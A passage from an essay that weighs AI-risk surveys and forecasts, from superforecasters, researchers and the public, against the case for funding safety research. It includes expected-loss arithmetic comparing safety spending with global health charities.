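| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress here means AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A 0.08% chance of at least 800 million deaths is an expected loss of at least 640,000 lives. That is fairly close to the million lives at stake in the normal world of the earlier worked example, though the panel's figure covers only the next few years. The later estimates are weaker evidence about a world of modest AI, because an assistant in 2030 might have far more powerful successors by 2100.

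Superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptical group in 2023, take smaller disasters seriously, and people could work to prevent these without believing in a takeover. Those on the panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

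### How much the support is worth

People who say they support safety research may have very different work in mind. Grace and colleagues' definition covers any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, so a researcher who wants better detection of fake videos and one who wants to prevent a takeover would both count towards the 70%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that the foreign policy specialists surveyed were especially concerned about job losses, democratic decline and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. Alignment research would do little about any of these problems.

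People can also say in a survey that society should do more without having to give anything up. In 2023, 70% of the researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority, but only 35% said that slower AI progress would make them more optimistic than the current speed or a faster one. Opinion may have changed since then. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures don't show how much opinion has changed, if at all.

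A request is more convincing when it comes from people whose own work it could slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Most signatories probably aren't sceptics, since the statement warns of systems that people can't understand or control. But one comment published with it argues that because AI could be as transformative as electricity, Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite comparison, people should be careful about how they introduce AI.

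The two sides might no longer agree when a proposal has real drawbacks. The AI Futures Project has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology would see little benefit in such a delay to offset its drawbacks.

People can also think safety work is useful without thinking it deserves money before other causes. In the 2023 survey, 54% of researchers said that AI doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

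The forecasts from the 2023 exercise show how large this difference can be. If an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the sceptics' estimate of a 0.12% chance implies an expected loss of 9.6 million lives. A $1 billion programme that prevented 1% of this loss would save 96,000 lives at about $10,400 each, roughly twice the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities. With the worried group's estimate of 20%, the same programme would save 16 million lives at about $63 each. A sceptic could therefore approve of the work and still give their own money to buy mosquito nets, unless they counted the programme's other benefits or thought it could prevent more than about 2% of the loss.
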